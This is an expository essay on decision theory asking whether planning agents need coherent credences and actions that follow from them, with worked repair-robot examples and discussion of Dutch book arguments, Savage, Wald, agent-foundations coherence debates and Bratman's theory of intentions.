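# Do planning agents need coherent beliefs, and actions that follow from them, to act well?

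## What a belief state is, and what it means for action to follow from it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent is usually a person, but it can also be a company, a robot or a computer program. In the standard account, an agent's beliefs about the world and its desires about how things should turn out together determine what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents this as the usual view but notes that it is open to dispute. The mathematician Thomas Bayes (1763) supplied some of the core ideas about revising beliefs. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that choices between gambles could be used to measure both belief and desire, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its best-known form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

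The account contains two claims, that an agent's beliefs are consistent with one another and that its actions follow from those beliefs. Real agents often seem to fall short of both. People carry out workable plans while holding opinions that conflict, and they sometimes act against opinions they would readily state. We need to define more exactly what each claim requires before we can ask whether agents act worse when they fall short of it.

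### Credences and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A belief state is everything an agent takes to be true or likely at a given moment, and in the simplest model it consists of one credence for each claim.

Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out these rules for a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. No credence is negative, the credences across the list add up to 1, and the credence in a broader claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that would make it true. If a walker has a credence of 0.5 that the afternoon will be dry, 0.3 that it will drizzle and 0.2 that it will pour, her credence in rain of some kind must be 0.5. If she also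 holds, when asked directly, that rain is 70 per cent likely, her credences are incoherent.

Coherence is a weak requirement, since a person's beliefs can be coherent and badly wrong. A walker with a credence of 0.99 in a dry afternoon and 0.01 in rain is coherent even if a storm is arriving.

### Updating on evidence

Coherence concerns an agent's credences at one moment. A further rule, called conditionalization, governs how they should change when evidence comes in. The agent assigns zero to every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. Suppose a reliable forecast rules out the downpour. The walker's credences of 0.5 for a dry afternoon and 0.3 for drizzle add up to 0.8, so she divides each by 0.8 and gets 0.625 and 0.375. The ratio between them should stay at five to three because the forecast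 does not distinguish between the two remaining possibilities, so it gives her no reason to shift credence from one to the other.

By the same procedure, an agent should revise her credences more when the evidence is surprising. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed starlight bending near the Sun, as Einstein's general theory of relativity had predicted. Suppose a physicist had started with a credence of 0.1 in the theory, 0.1 in the light bending for some other reason and 0.8 in its not bending at all. After the observation, her credence in the theory would be 0.5. If she had started with 0.8 in the light bending for some other reason and only 0.1 in its not bending, her credence in the theory would have risen from 0.1 to about 0.11.

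An agent that updates correctly can still reach unreasonable conclusions, because the result also depends on its prior, the credences it held before the evidence arrived. After seeing a hundred black ravens, an agent with one coherent prior may become more confident that the next will be black, while an agent with another becomes less confident. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, which roughly means that an agent should spread its credence evenly unless it has a reason not to.

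### From belief to action

The belief–action link is the rule or mechanism by which an agent's beliefs, with its goals, settle what it does. Decision theory's standard candidate is the expected-utility rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts it in a slogan: "choose the act with the highest expected utility." A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its credence in the circumstances that would produce it, and adds up the results. In Savage's notation, with *f* for an act, *s* for a state of the world, *u* for utility and *P* for credence:

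U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s)

Suppose the walker values a walk without an umbrella at 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and a walk with an umbrella at 6 in either case. Before the forecast, her credence in rain is 0.5, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 5 and she should take it. The forecast lowers her credence in rain to 0.375, which raises the expected utility of leaving it at home to 6.25, so she should leave it.

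Her choice changed because her credence crossed a decision threshold, the credence at which one action becomes better than another. For a gamble with a good and a bad outcome against a certain alternative, the threshold for taking the gamble is

(value of the certain option − value of the bad outcome) ÷ (value of the good outcome − value of the bad outcome).

The walker's threshold is 0.6, so she should leave the umbrella behind only if her credence in a dry afternoon is above 0.6. The threshold does not depend on the scale of the utilities. Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured utilities by looking for such thresholds. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters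 of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can be set at 0, 0.75 and 1, or at 1, 4 and 5, and the threshold is 0.75 either way.

An agent that plans under uncertainty has to trade outcomes off against each other, so it needs some measure, such as these numbers, of how much better one outcome is than another. A goal alone does not provide one. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, a textbook by the computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to minimise the probability of injury in a car accident. Such an agent would never walk down a pavement, or even go to the ground floor of a building.

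### A repair robot with two answers

A repair robot is sent to a stalled machine. Either the pump or something else is faulty, but not both. The robot can replace the pump, which is worth 10 if the pump is faulty and 0 otherwise, or call an engineer, which is always worth 5. Its decision threshold for replacing the pump is therefore a 0.5 probability that the pump is faulty.

The robot gives a credence of 0.6 when asked whether the pump is faulty, and 0.6 again when asked whether something else is at fault. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The second implies a credence of only 0.4 that the pump is faulty, so the robot's action depends on which answer its planning software happens to use.

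| Question consulted | Implied credence that the pump is faulty | Expected utility of replacing it | Better choice if the engineer is worth 5 | Better choice if the engineer is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pump faulty? | 0.6 | 6 | Replace the pump | Replace the pump |
| Is something else at fault? | 0.4 | 4 | Call the engineer | Replace the pump |

If the engineer is worth only 2, the threshold falls to 0.2. Both 0.6 and 0.4 are above it, so the robot replaces the pump either way and the inconsistency does no harm in this choice. The two answers lead to different actions only when the engineer is worth between 4 and 6, which puts the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

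### Three demands that can come apart

The robot as described fails one of the three demands, that its beliefs be coherent at any given moment. With small changes to the example, its beliefs would be coherent, but it would fail to update them consistently over time or fail to choose actions that follow from them.

Suppose the robot starts with coherent credences of 0.4 in a faulty pump, 0.4 in a stuck valve and 0.2 in a broken sensor. A test then rules out the valve. Conditionalization would raise the pump to two thirds and the sensor to one third, and with the engineer worth 5, the robot should replace the pump. Instead, a software flaw adds the valve's 0.4 to the sensor, leaving the pump at 0.4 and the sensor at 0.6. These credences still add up to 1. The robot calls the engineer, which is the right choice given a credence of 0.4 in the pump, so its only error is in how it updated its credences.

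Now suppose the robot updates correctly, reaches a credence of two thirds, and calls the engineer anyway because a separate safety routine overrides its planner. Its beliefs are coherent at each moment and over time, so checking its credences would reveal no fault, but its action does not follow from them.

Human choices show a similar gap. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which everyone knows the chances, so incoherent credences cannot explain the result. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an organiser draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many of the same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. Under the expected-utility rule, no assignment of utilities to these sums fits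 both preferences, because the first requires 34 tickets paying $2,400 to have a higher total utility than 33 paying $2,500 and one paying nothing, and the second requires the reverse.

These people are not necessarily choosing badly. A common defence is that ending up with nothing is worse when one could have had $2,400 for certain. If so, the sums of money do not fully describe the outcomes. The case does show that agents can accept the same probabilities and still follow different rules for choosing an action based on them.

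Decision theorists differ over details of that rule too. Savage's formula weights outcomes by the agent's credence in states of the world, and it works only if the act does not affect how likely those states are. A smoker deciding whether to quit is naturally uncertain about how long she will live, and quitting changes the odds. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that the agent instead use its credences on the supposition that it performs the act. The two versions agree about the robot, since replacing the pump has no bearing on whether the old one was faulty.

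### Stored beliefs and as-if beliefs

The robot's credences are numbers inside the machine that an engineer could look up. Many agents' credences can't be looked up this way, so theorists often ascribe beliefs to them based on what they do. If someone would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage used preferences of this kind to define what it is to find one event more likely than another. He then proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of coherent credences, together with a set of utilities, represents the agent as following the expected-utility rule. The proof does not require anything inside the agent to correspond to those credences. They are as-if beliefs, which an observer ascribes because they predict behaviour.

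In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading of credence with one that treats credence as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 2.1*, divide an agent into a body and a controller, which has limited memory and computing power and turns sensory data into commands. The designer decides how much the controller remembers. *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of their textbook, uses "belief state" for whatever the agent remembers, which need not include any credences. At one extreme, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an agent whose model of the world is so good that it can ignore its sensors and work out what to do by reasoning alone. At the other extreme, a purely reactive system responds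 to what it senses and updates no internal state. Systems between these extremes predict what will happen and correct the prediction against their sensors, in some cases by Bayes' rule, the formula behind conditionalization.

A reactive repair robot might replace the pump whenever a vibration reading exceeds 70 and call the engineer otherwise. This is a policy, a rule that maps an agent's observations, and its goal if it has one, to an action. The robot stores no credence about the pump, but if calling the engineer is worth 5, an observer can describe the robot as if its credence that the pump is faulty were above 0.5 at readings over 70 and below 0.5 at lower readings. If the value of calling the engineer drops to 2 and the policy stays the same, the observer has to change the credence at the cut-off to 0.2, even though the robot has learned nothing about pumps.

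Stored and as-if beliefs therefore differ in how an observer can test whether action follows from belief. An engineer can compare a stored credence with the agent's action and find a mismatch. If an observer instead infers the credence from that same action, assuming that the agent follows the expected-utility rule, the two must match. The observer can test as-if beliefs only by inferring them from some choices and using them to predict others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar puzzle about decision theory as a whole, which seems to require both consistent attitudes and a preference for the means to one's ends. Theorems like Savage's appear to merge the two requirements into one, although some ways of being consistent may have little to do with pursuing one's ends.

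Engineers have a further reason not to assume that an agent can settle its beliefs before considering its actions. Poole and Mackworth call a control problem separable if an agent can first find the best model of the world and then use it to find the best action, and they report that most control problems are not separable. Which model is best usually depends on what the agent will do with it. This is a weaker reason to doubt coherence, since an agent that considers several models could still weigh them with coherent credences.

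### What counts as acting well

Whether the repair robot's inconsistency is a defect depends partly on the measure used. One measure is whether the agent is open to a sure loss, which is a set of bets that the agent would accept individually, given its credences, but that together lose money whatever happens. The robot would pay 6 for a bet that returns 10 if the pump is faulty, and another 6 for a bet that returns 10 if something else is faulty. If it buys both, it pays 12, collects 10 and loses 2 in either case.

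Regret is how far an agent's result falls short of the best achievable result. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.4 that the pump is faulty. If the robot acts on its credence of 0.6 and replaces the pump, it gets 4 on average. Calling the engineer would have got it 5, so its regret is 1. If calling the engineer were worth only 2, replacing the pump would be the best choice and the regret would be zero.

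Accuracy measures how close credences are to the truth, regardless of actions. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Whichever fault is real, one of the robot's two answers of 0.6 is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, and the squares of these errors add up to 0.52. Two answers of 0.5 would have given a slightly lower, and so better, total of 0.50 in either case.

So with the engineer worth 2, the robot makes the best available choice about the pump, though it is open to a sure loss and less accurate than it could have been. Philosophers who argue from sure losses treat that openness as a sign that the robot's credences are irrational. Someone who only wants the machine repaired may care about the choice it makes, at least until the engineer's price changes. A robot that faces many such choices, with thresholds across the range, is more likely to meet one where its two answers matter.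 There are theorems on whether success across many tasks requires a world model, meaning information that predicts what follows from each action in each situation. The question is then which of the three demands (coherence at a moment, consistent updating and the belief–action link) an agent must meet, how closely, and for which tasks.

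## The view that inconsistent beliefs lead to avoidable losses

The best-known argument that an agent needs coherent credences is that incoherent ones can make it lose money needlessly. Ramsey mentioned this argument in passing in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti built it into his theory of probability in the 1930s. Later theorists extended it to belief updating and to choices that don't involve betting. Some AI researchers now use it to predict how very capable machines will behave.

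### Sure losses

De Finetti treated a credence as a price, so an agent with a credence of 0.6 in a claim should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The repair robot lost money this way on its two answers of 0.6. At these stakes, it pays 1.20 for two tickets that together return 1.

Credences that add up to less than 1 also lead to a sure loss, because the bettor can buy tickets instead of selling them. An agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.4 sells the two tickets for 0.80 and then has to pay out 1.

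The same method works against the walker who gave drizzle a credence of 0.3, a downpour 0.2, and rain of any kind 0.7. She buys a ticket on rain for 0.70 and sells tickets on drizzle and on a downpour for 0.30 and 0.20. If it rains, she collects 1 on the ticket she bought and owes 1 on one of the tickets she sold. If it stays dry, no ticket pays, so she loses 0.20 either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a method like this for every rule of probability. Together, these methods prove that whenever an agent's prices break the rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

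The danger of a guaranteed loss would be a poor argument for coherence if coherent agents faced it too. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that they do not, at least for finite sets of bets. Each bet at a coherent agent's prices has an expected value of zero by the agent's own credences, and so does any combination of such bets. An expected value is a weighted average of the possible results, so it can't be zero if every result is a loss.

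David Lewis devised a version of the argument for updating, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973. It applies to the repair robot whose software moves credence to the wrong fault after a valve test. Before the test, the robot has credence 0.4 in a faulty pump, 0.4 in a stuck valve and 0.2 in a broken sensor. If the test rules out the valve, its credence in the pump will stay at 0.4 instead of rising to two thirds. A bettor who knows about the flaw sells the robot three tickets before the test, each at a price that matches its credences.

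| Ticket pays out if | Payout | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The pump is faulty | 150 | 60 |
| The valve is stuck | 100 | 40 |
| The valve is not stuck | 40 | 24 |

The robot has paid 124. If the valve turns out to be stuck, it collects 100. If not, it collects 40, and the bettor offers to buy back the pump ticket for 60. The robot accepts because its credence in the pump is still 0.4. Either way it ends up with 100, a loss of 24. A robot that conditionalized would have asked 100 for the pump ticket. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who plans to conditionalize is safe from strategies like this one.

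The updating argument is weaker than the argument about credences at one moment. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bettor has to know in advance how the robot will respond to the test. If an agent has no fixed plan for updating, the bettor cannot work out which tickets to sell. Dmitri Gallow has also shown that if the possible pieces of evidence overlap, even an agent that conditionalizes can face a sure loss. The argument therefore counts against adopting a faulty updating rule, but leaves open whether an agent needs a rule at all.

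Ramsey treated the lost money as secondary. He wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". The robot with credences of 0.6 in a faulty pump and 0.6 in some other fault is an example. Whether it buys a ticket on the pump for 0.60 or sells a ticket on the other fault for 0.40, it gains 0.40 if the pump is faulty and loses 0.60 if it is not. Yet it considers the purchase fair and the sale a bad deal. The philosopher Brad Armendt calls this a divided mind. On this reading, the sure loss is a symptom of a more basic problem, which is that the robot gives the same option two different values.

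### What Savage and Wald proved

Savage's theorem also connects incoherent credences with inconsistent choices, but it starts from the choices. Savage assumed that an agent prefers one of any two acts or is indifferent between them, and that its preferences contain no cycles. He also assumed the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them. The usual Allais choices violate this principle. He further assumed that an agent who would rather stake a small prize on heads than on tails would do the same with a large prize. His other assumptions are more technical, including one that requires the agent to divide the possibilities very finely.

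Savage used these assumptions to derive the single set of coherent credences described earlier. An agent whose choices reflect incoherent credences must therefore violate at least one of the assumptions. But the theorem isn't about losses, and it doesn't explain why an agent should satisfy the assumptions.

The statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem, which does concern losses. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. Suppose the repair robot has a vibration gauge that reads high 80 per cent of the time when the pump is faulty and 20 per cent of the time when something else is faulty. The values are the same as before, 10 for replacing a faulty pump and 5 for calling the engineer. The robot has four possible policies.

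| Policy | Average result if the pump is faulty | Average result if something else is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Always replace the pump | 10 | 0 |
| Always call the engineer | 5 | 5 |
| Replace the pump on a high reading, call on a low one | 9 | 4 |
| Replace the pump on a low reading, call on a high one | 6 | 1 |

The last policy uses the gauge backwards, and using it correctly does better whichever part is faulty. The backwards policy is therefore never the best choice, whatever one's credence that the pump is faulty. Each of the other policies is best for some credences: always calling the engineer below 0.2, using the gauge correctly between 0.2 and 0.8, and always replacing the pump above 0.8.

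Wald's theorem generalises this pattern. In problems with a finite number of circumstances and actions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some coherent set of credences that rules out none of the circumstances. This can be seen by plotting each policy as a point, with its result for a faulty pump on one axis and its result for another fault on the other. The undominated policies, including those that choose between actions at random, lie along the upper right-hand edge. A straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge with no policy beyond it, and its slope gives credences for which that policy is best.

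Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the theory of rational agents, argues in *Complete Class* that this result is a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the alternatives. It doesn't involve bettors, and its only grounds for criticising a policy are the policy's results. But the theorem needs strong assumptions. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* objects that it assumes from the outset that the agent has a utility function. In the robot example, the values of 10, 5 and 0 were given, as was the gauge's error rate.

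The theorem also does not show that the robot has beliefs. The robot could carry out the same policy with a switch wired to the gauge, and its credences would then be only as-if beliefs. The theorem does not identify a single credence either, since any value between 0.2 and 0.8 fits this policy. An undominated policy can still be a bad one. For example, always calling the engineer is undominated even in a factory where the pump causes nine in ten breakdowns.

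### Coherence in agent foundations

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents mathematically. Its founders hoped to draw conclusions about machines that did not yet exist, and arguments from avoidable losses seemed to apply to any capable agent, however it worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of these arguments in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He argues that if we can't describe an agent as maximising expected utility, it must be following a dominated strategy somewhere, giving up something it wants and getting nothing in return.

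His examples include a hospital administrator who has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose the administrator turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three lives and spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one. No single price per life fits both decisions, and he could save more people by moving the money. If he makes every such improvement, an observer can describe him as valuing lives at a consistent price, apart from complications over options too large for his budget. He need not have a price in mind, and may find the idea offensive.

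Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to credences. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails will swap an apple for a gamble that pays 0.8 of an apple on either result, because it values the gamble at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. It loses 0.2 of an apple however the coin lands. An agent whose credences in all the possible outcomes add up to only 0.9 will refuse to swap an apple for a guaranteed 1.1 apples, because it values the offer at 0.99 apples. It therefore misses a certain gain of 0.1 of an apple.

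He says that these cases illustrate theorems, and that the real argument is the complete class theorem, which he does not know how to demonstrate simply. He also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He suggests that a machine much more capable than people might still look coherent to them, because they could not find its remaining mistakes.

In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result of this kind in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Their agent moves from state to state for a fixed number of steps, always knows where each action leads, and cares only about where it ends up. Suppose it can reach any state from any other at every step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts in state A, it stays there although it could move to B, so the policy is optimal only if A is at least as good as B. By the same reasoning, B must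 be at least as good as A, since the agent could also start in B. This holds for every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only if all the end states are equally good, in which case it doesn't matter what the agent does.

To generalise the example, Wentworth and Lorell work backwards from the last step. The value of a state is the value of the best end state that the agent can reach from it. If an optimal policy sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A at the same step, A and B must have equal values, and so must the end states that the policy reaches from them. If a chain of such equalities connects all the end states, the policy can't be optimal for any goal that values some end states more than others. Wentworth and Lorell expect the result to hold approximately for agents that are close to optimal.

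The theorem is a response to the common complaint that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The complaint is true if the utility function can reward each individual action, but not if the agent cares only about the final state. However, the toy theorem has no bearing on credences, because the agent is never uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell note that their proof fails once the agent is unsure which state it is in, and say they would like a theorem from which the agent's probabilities could also be derived.

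### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *there are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems writers in this field usually cite supports the claim that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Dominated strategies do not appear in Savage's theorem. The sure-loss theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it restricts an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

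Completeness is the assumption that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley contrasts indifference with a gap in the agent's preferences. If someone is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes her prefer that pot. If she can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the choice. An agent with such a gap can't be represented as maximising expected utility, because that would assign each option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

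Completeness matters for beliefs because Savage derives an agent's credences from its preferences among gambles. Suppose the repair robot has no preference between winning a prize if the pump is faulty and winning the same prize if a fair coin lands heads, and still has none if either prize is slightly larger. Then no single credence in a faulty pump fits its preferences, but a range may, say from 0.4 to 0.6. The robot will buy a ticket that pays 1 if the pump is faulty for less than 0.40, sell one for more than 0.60, and do neither at prices in between.

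If the robot treats the opposite claim in the same way, it never pays more than 0.80 for a pair of tickets that returns 1, so it is safe from the loss that de Finetti described. But it could still miss a certain gain. If someone offered it the two tickets one after the other for 0.45 each, it might turn both down, although together they cost 0.90 and return 1. It can avoid this mistake by considering the two offers together, since the pair is worth 1 for every credence in the range.

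Thornley's remedy for gaps in preferences also applies across a series of choices. An agent with such gaps might trade one option for another when it has no definite preference between them, then trade that for a slightly worse version of the first. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley argues that an agent that foresees the offers and has transitive preferences can follow this rule without ever having to act against its preferences.

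Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. On a looser definition, a coherence theorem is any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid a corresponding kind of self-defeating behaviour. One critic proved a small theorem like this: if no series of paid swaps can lead an agent back to where it started, the agent has no cyclical preferences. Thornley accepted the proof, but noted that an agent without cyclical preferences may still be far from maximising expected utility. Another critical reply was that any summary in English leaves out some of a theorem's assumptions. The two sides ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had misled anyone.

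Completeness is a substantial assumption, and the general claim fails without it, so the dispute is about more than a word. But Thornley's criticism is mostly aimed at the expected-utility rule, which is one account of how beliefs and actions are linked. It doesn't refute the sure-loss theorem, which is a result about credences. Whether agents need coherent credences then depends on how much follows from that theorem.

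### Refusing the bets

An agent loses money in the way de Finetti described only if someone offers the right bets and the agent accepts them. Most agents never meet such a person, and an agent who did could decline to bet. Ramsey acknowledged that people may have a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Even if the stakes are high enough to overcome that reluctance, an agent may be willing to accept each bet alone but not all of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because taking both would put his bus fare at risk.

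The philosopher Alan Hájek noticed that incoherent credences can also guarantee a gain. If someone buys both tickets from the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the agent receives 1.20, pays out 1 and gains 0.20 for certain. If a possible sure loss is a reason to be coherent, a possible sure gain seems to be a reason not to be. Hájek solves this by assuming that agents accept bets that seem favourable to them as well as bets that seem fair. A coherent agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell the two tickets for 0.60 each, so an agent doesn't need to be incoherent to make a sure gain.

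A bookmaker who must publish prices and let customers choose which side to take can't refuse bets, so she has a good reason to make her prices coherent. But her prices can reasonably differ from her credences. Suppose she has to price a mathematical statement that is either provable or contradictory, and she can't tell which. A credence of 0.5 seems sensible, although a customer who knew the answer would be certain to win money from her at that price. Logical induction is one attempt to define coherence for reasoners in this position.

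A better reply to all these objections is that ordinary choices can cause the same losses as a bettor could. Suppose two machines break down with the same fault. For the first machine, calling the engineer is worth 5.5. The robot's planner queries its beliefs about whether the pump is faulty and calculates from the answer that replacing the pump is worth 6, so the robot replaces it. For the second machine, calling the engineer is worth only 4.5. This time the planner queries its beliefs about whether something else is faulty and calculates that replacing the pump is worth 4, so the robot calls the engineer.

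If the pumps are faulty, the robot gets 10 + 4.5 = 14.5. If something else is faulty, it gets 0 + 4.5 = 4.5. If it had called the engineer to the first machine and replaced the pump on the second, it would have got 15.5 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. So it loses 1 whatever the fault, even though it never placed a bet.

The robot loses only because both of its answers affect what it does. If its planner always asked whether the pump was faulty, the robot would act exactly like an agent with a coherent credence of 0.6, and the unused answer would cause no loss. As with a single machine, the two answers matter only when the engineer is worth between 4 and 6.

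The philosopher Brian Hedden identified a related assumption in the sure-loss argument. The robot values a ticket on the pump at 0.60 by using its credence of 0.6 that the pump is faulty and assuming a credence of 0.4 that it is not. But its actual credence that something else is faulty is 0.6. If it used that number, a ticket costing 0.60 would have an expected value of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.12, and it would refuse to buy. It would consider 0.50 a fair price for each ticket, and if it bought both at that price, it would spend 1 and get 1 back.

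The same point applies to Yudkowsky's coin. His agent values the gamble at 1.04 apples because its credences add up to 1.3, but values the apple it already has at 1. If the agent multiplied that apple by the same credences, it would value the apple at 1.3 and keep it. Credences that add up to the wrong total therefore do damage only if the agent fails to apply all of them, in the same way, to every option.

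*Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen, 2001) raises the more general worry that both sure-loss arguments and arguments from theorems like Savage's depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, and preferences are not clearly a matter of what it is reasonable to believe. This dependence is less troubling when the question is whether agents need coherence to act well, since that question is about preferences and actions. But it limits the conclusion, because the arguments assume that an agent's actions follow from its credences. They give no reason to expect coherence among credences that have no influence on what the agent does.

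### Coherence as a pressure

None of this shows that capable agents must be coherent. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence arguments describe an incentive to become more coherent. An agent that notices it is wasting something it values has a reason to change, and its designers have a reason to change it. It is also at a disadvantage if it competes with agents that waste less.

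Grace was responding to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that even a creature twitching on the ground maximises some utility function, one that gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. He concluded that we can infer nothing about how an agent will behave from coherence alone. Grace replied that whether an agent is coherent depends on its behaviour together with the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits.

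In her example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. If the program aims to get its user a good membership and to save money, but weighs those aims differently in different comparisons, then it or its makers have a reason to correct how it weighs them. An observer could instead suppose that the program's only aim is to agree to things.

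This argument applies clearly to agents that store credences. An engineer who finds two conflicting answers in the repair robot's memory can predict trouble and fix the conflict before the robot makes a bad choice. The argument applies less clearly to a robot that only follows a switch. AI Impacts notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that the arguments apply only to agents with preferences that their choices might frustrate, so some possible agents would face no pressure to become coherent.

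Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure to become coherent is. Removing an inconsistency takes effort, and an agent has little reason to bother if the inconsistency rarely affects its choices or does little harm when it does. Researchers can measure how often an inconsistency affects choices and how much harm it does. She points out that people have had hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution to become coherent, and they still make the choices Allais described.

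## The view that making plans requires consistent beliefs and intentions

People who go on holiday or build a house make many of their decisions long before they act on them. Under the expected-utility rule, an earlier decision matters only if it has changed the agent's credences or utilities. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this account leaves out intentions, which are neither beliefs nor desires. He also argued that an agent's intentions must be consistent with one another and with its beliefs. His case for consistency depends on what plans are for and, unlike the sure-loss arguments, doesn't involve bets.

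### Why agents make partial plans

*BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) explains that, in Bratman's theory, agents have two reasons to plan. They often have little time to deliberate when they need to act, and they need to coordinate both with other people and with their own later actions.

Their example is a traveller who forms the intention in autumn to go to Paris in spring. She hasn't settled the dates, transport or hotel, and doing so before she knows her work schedule would waste effort. Over the following months she picks a weekend, then decides to go by train rather than plane, then chooses the 7 a.m. train over the 9 a.m. one. Her plan is partial at every stage, and she fills in details as she needs them.

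A traveler's intention to visit Paris differs from a mere desire to see it because the intention commits her to going. She doesn't reconsider each time she sees an advertisement for Rome. She will drop the intention once she has made the trip, if she comes to believe she can't make it, or if she gives up some larger purpose the trip was meant to serve.

The intention also affects her later reasoning. She now has to work out how to carry it out, including how to get there and where to stay. The intention also filters her options. Once she has settled on the train, she no longer needs to look at flights, which saves time but risks missing a cheap one.

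The filter does not exclude everything that conflicts with her beliefs. Suppose that before she picks a weekend, she believes she will be at home on a certain Saturday, only because she usually is. Going to Paris that day conflicts with this belief, but the option is admissible because she would drop the belief if she decided to go. If she believes that the railway will be on strike that day, however, deciding to take the train won't change her belief, so the filter should exclude the train.

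### The two requirements

Bratman's requirements concern outright belief, which means taking something to be true rather than having some credence in it. Núñez (2019), in *Requirements of intention in light of belief*, points out that even an agent that calculates expected utilities relies on outright beliefs. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella may use her credence in rain, but she takes for granted that the umbrella would keep her dry. If she also assigned a credence to every way in which an umbrella can fail, the calculation would soon become unmanageable.

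The first requirement is consistency. It should be possible for the agent to do everything she intends in a world where her beliefs are true. The second is means–end coherence. If the agent intends an end, and believes she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, she must intend that means. "Coherence" here has nothing to do with probabilities. The traveller doesn't break this requirement if she has no hotel in mind in autumn, because she can still choose one later.

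Suppose someone intends to catch the 7 a.m. train on Saturday and to give a talk in her home town at 9 a.m. that day, but believes she can't do both. She buys an €80 train ticket and spends two evenings preparing the talk. If her belief is true, she will waste either the money or the evenings.

Now suppose she cancels the talk. She still intends to catch the train and believes she must book by Thursday, but she doesn't intend to book. Her intentions don't conflict, but Thursday passes without her booking, so she has no seat.

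Both plans fail because her beliefs are true. If the organisers had moved the talk to Friday without her knowledge, she could have carried out her inconsistent plan. And a consistent plan fails if the train she intends to catch doesn't exist. So meeting the requirements helps a plan succeed only to the extent that the beliefs behind it are accurate.

### Whether intending requires believing

The consistency requirement would be easy to explain if intending to do something always involved believing that one will do it. Anyone who intended two things she believed incompatible would then have inconsistent beliefs, so we would not need a separate rule for intentions.

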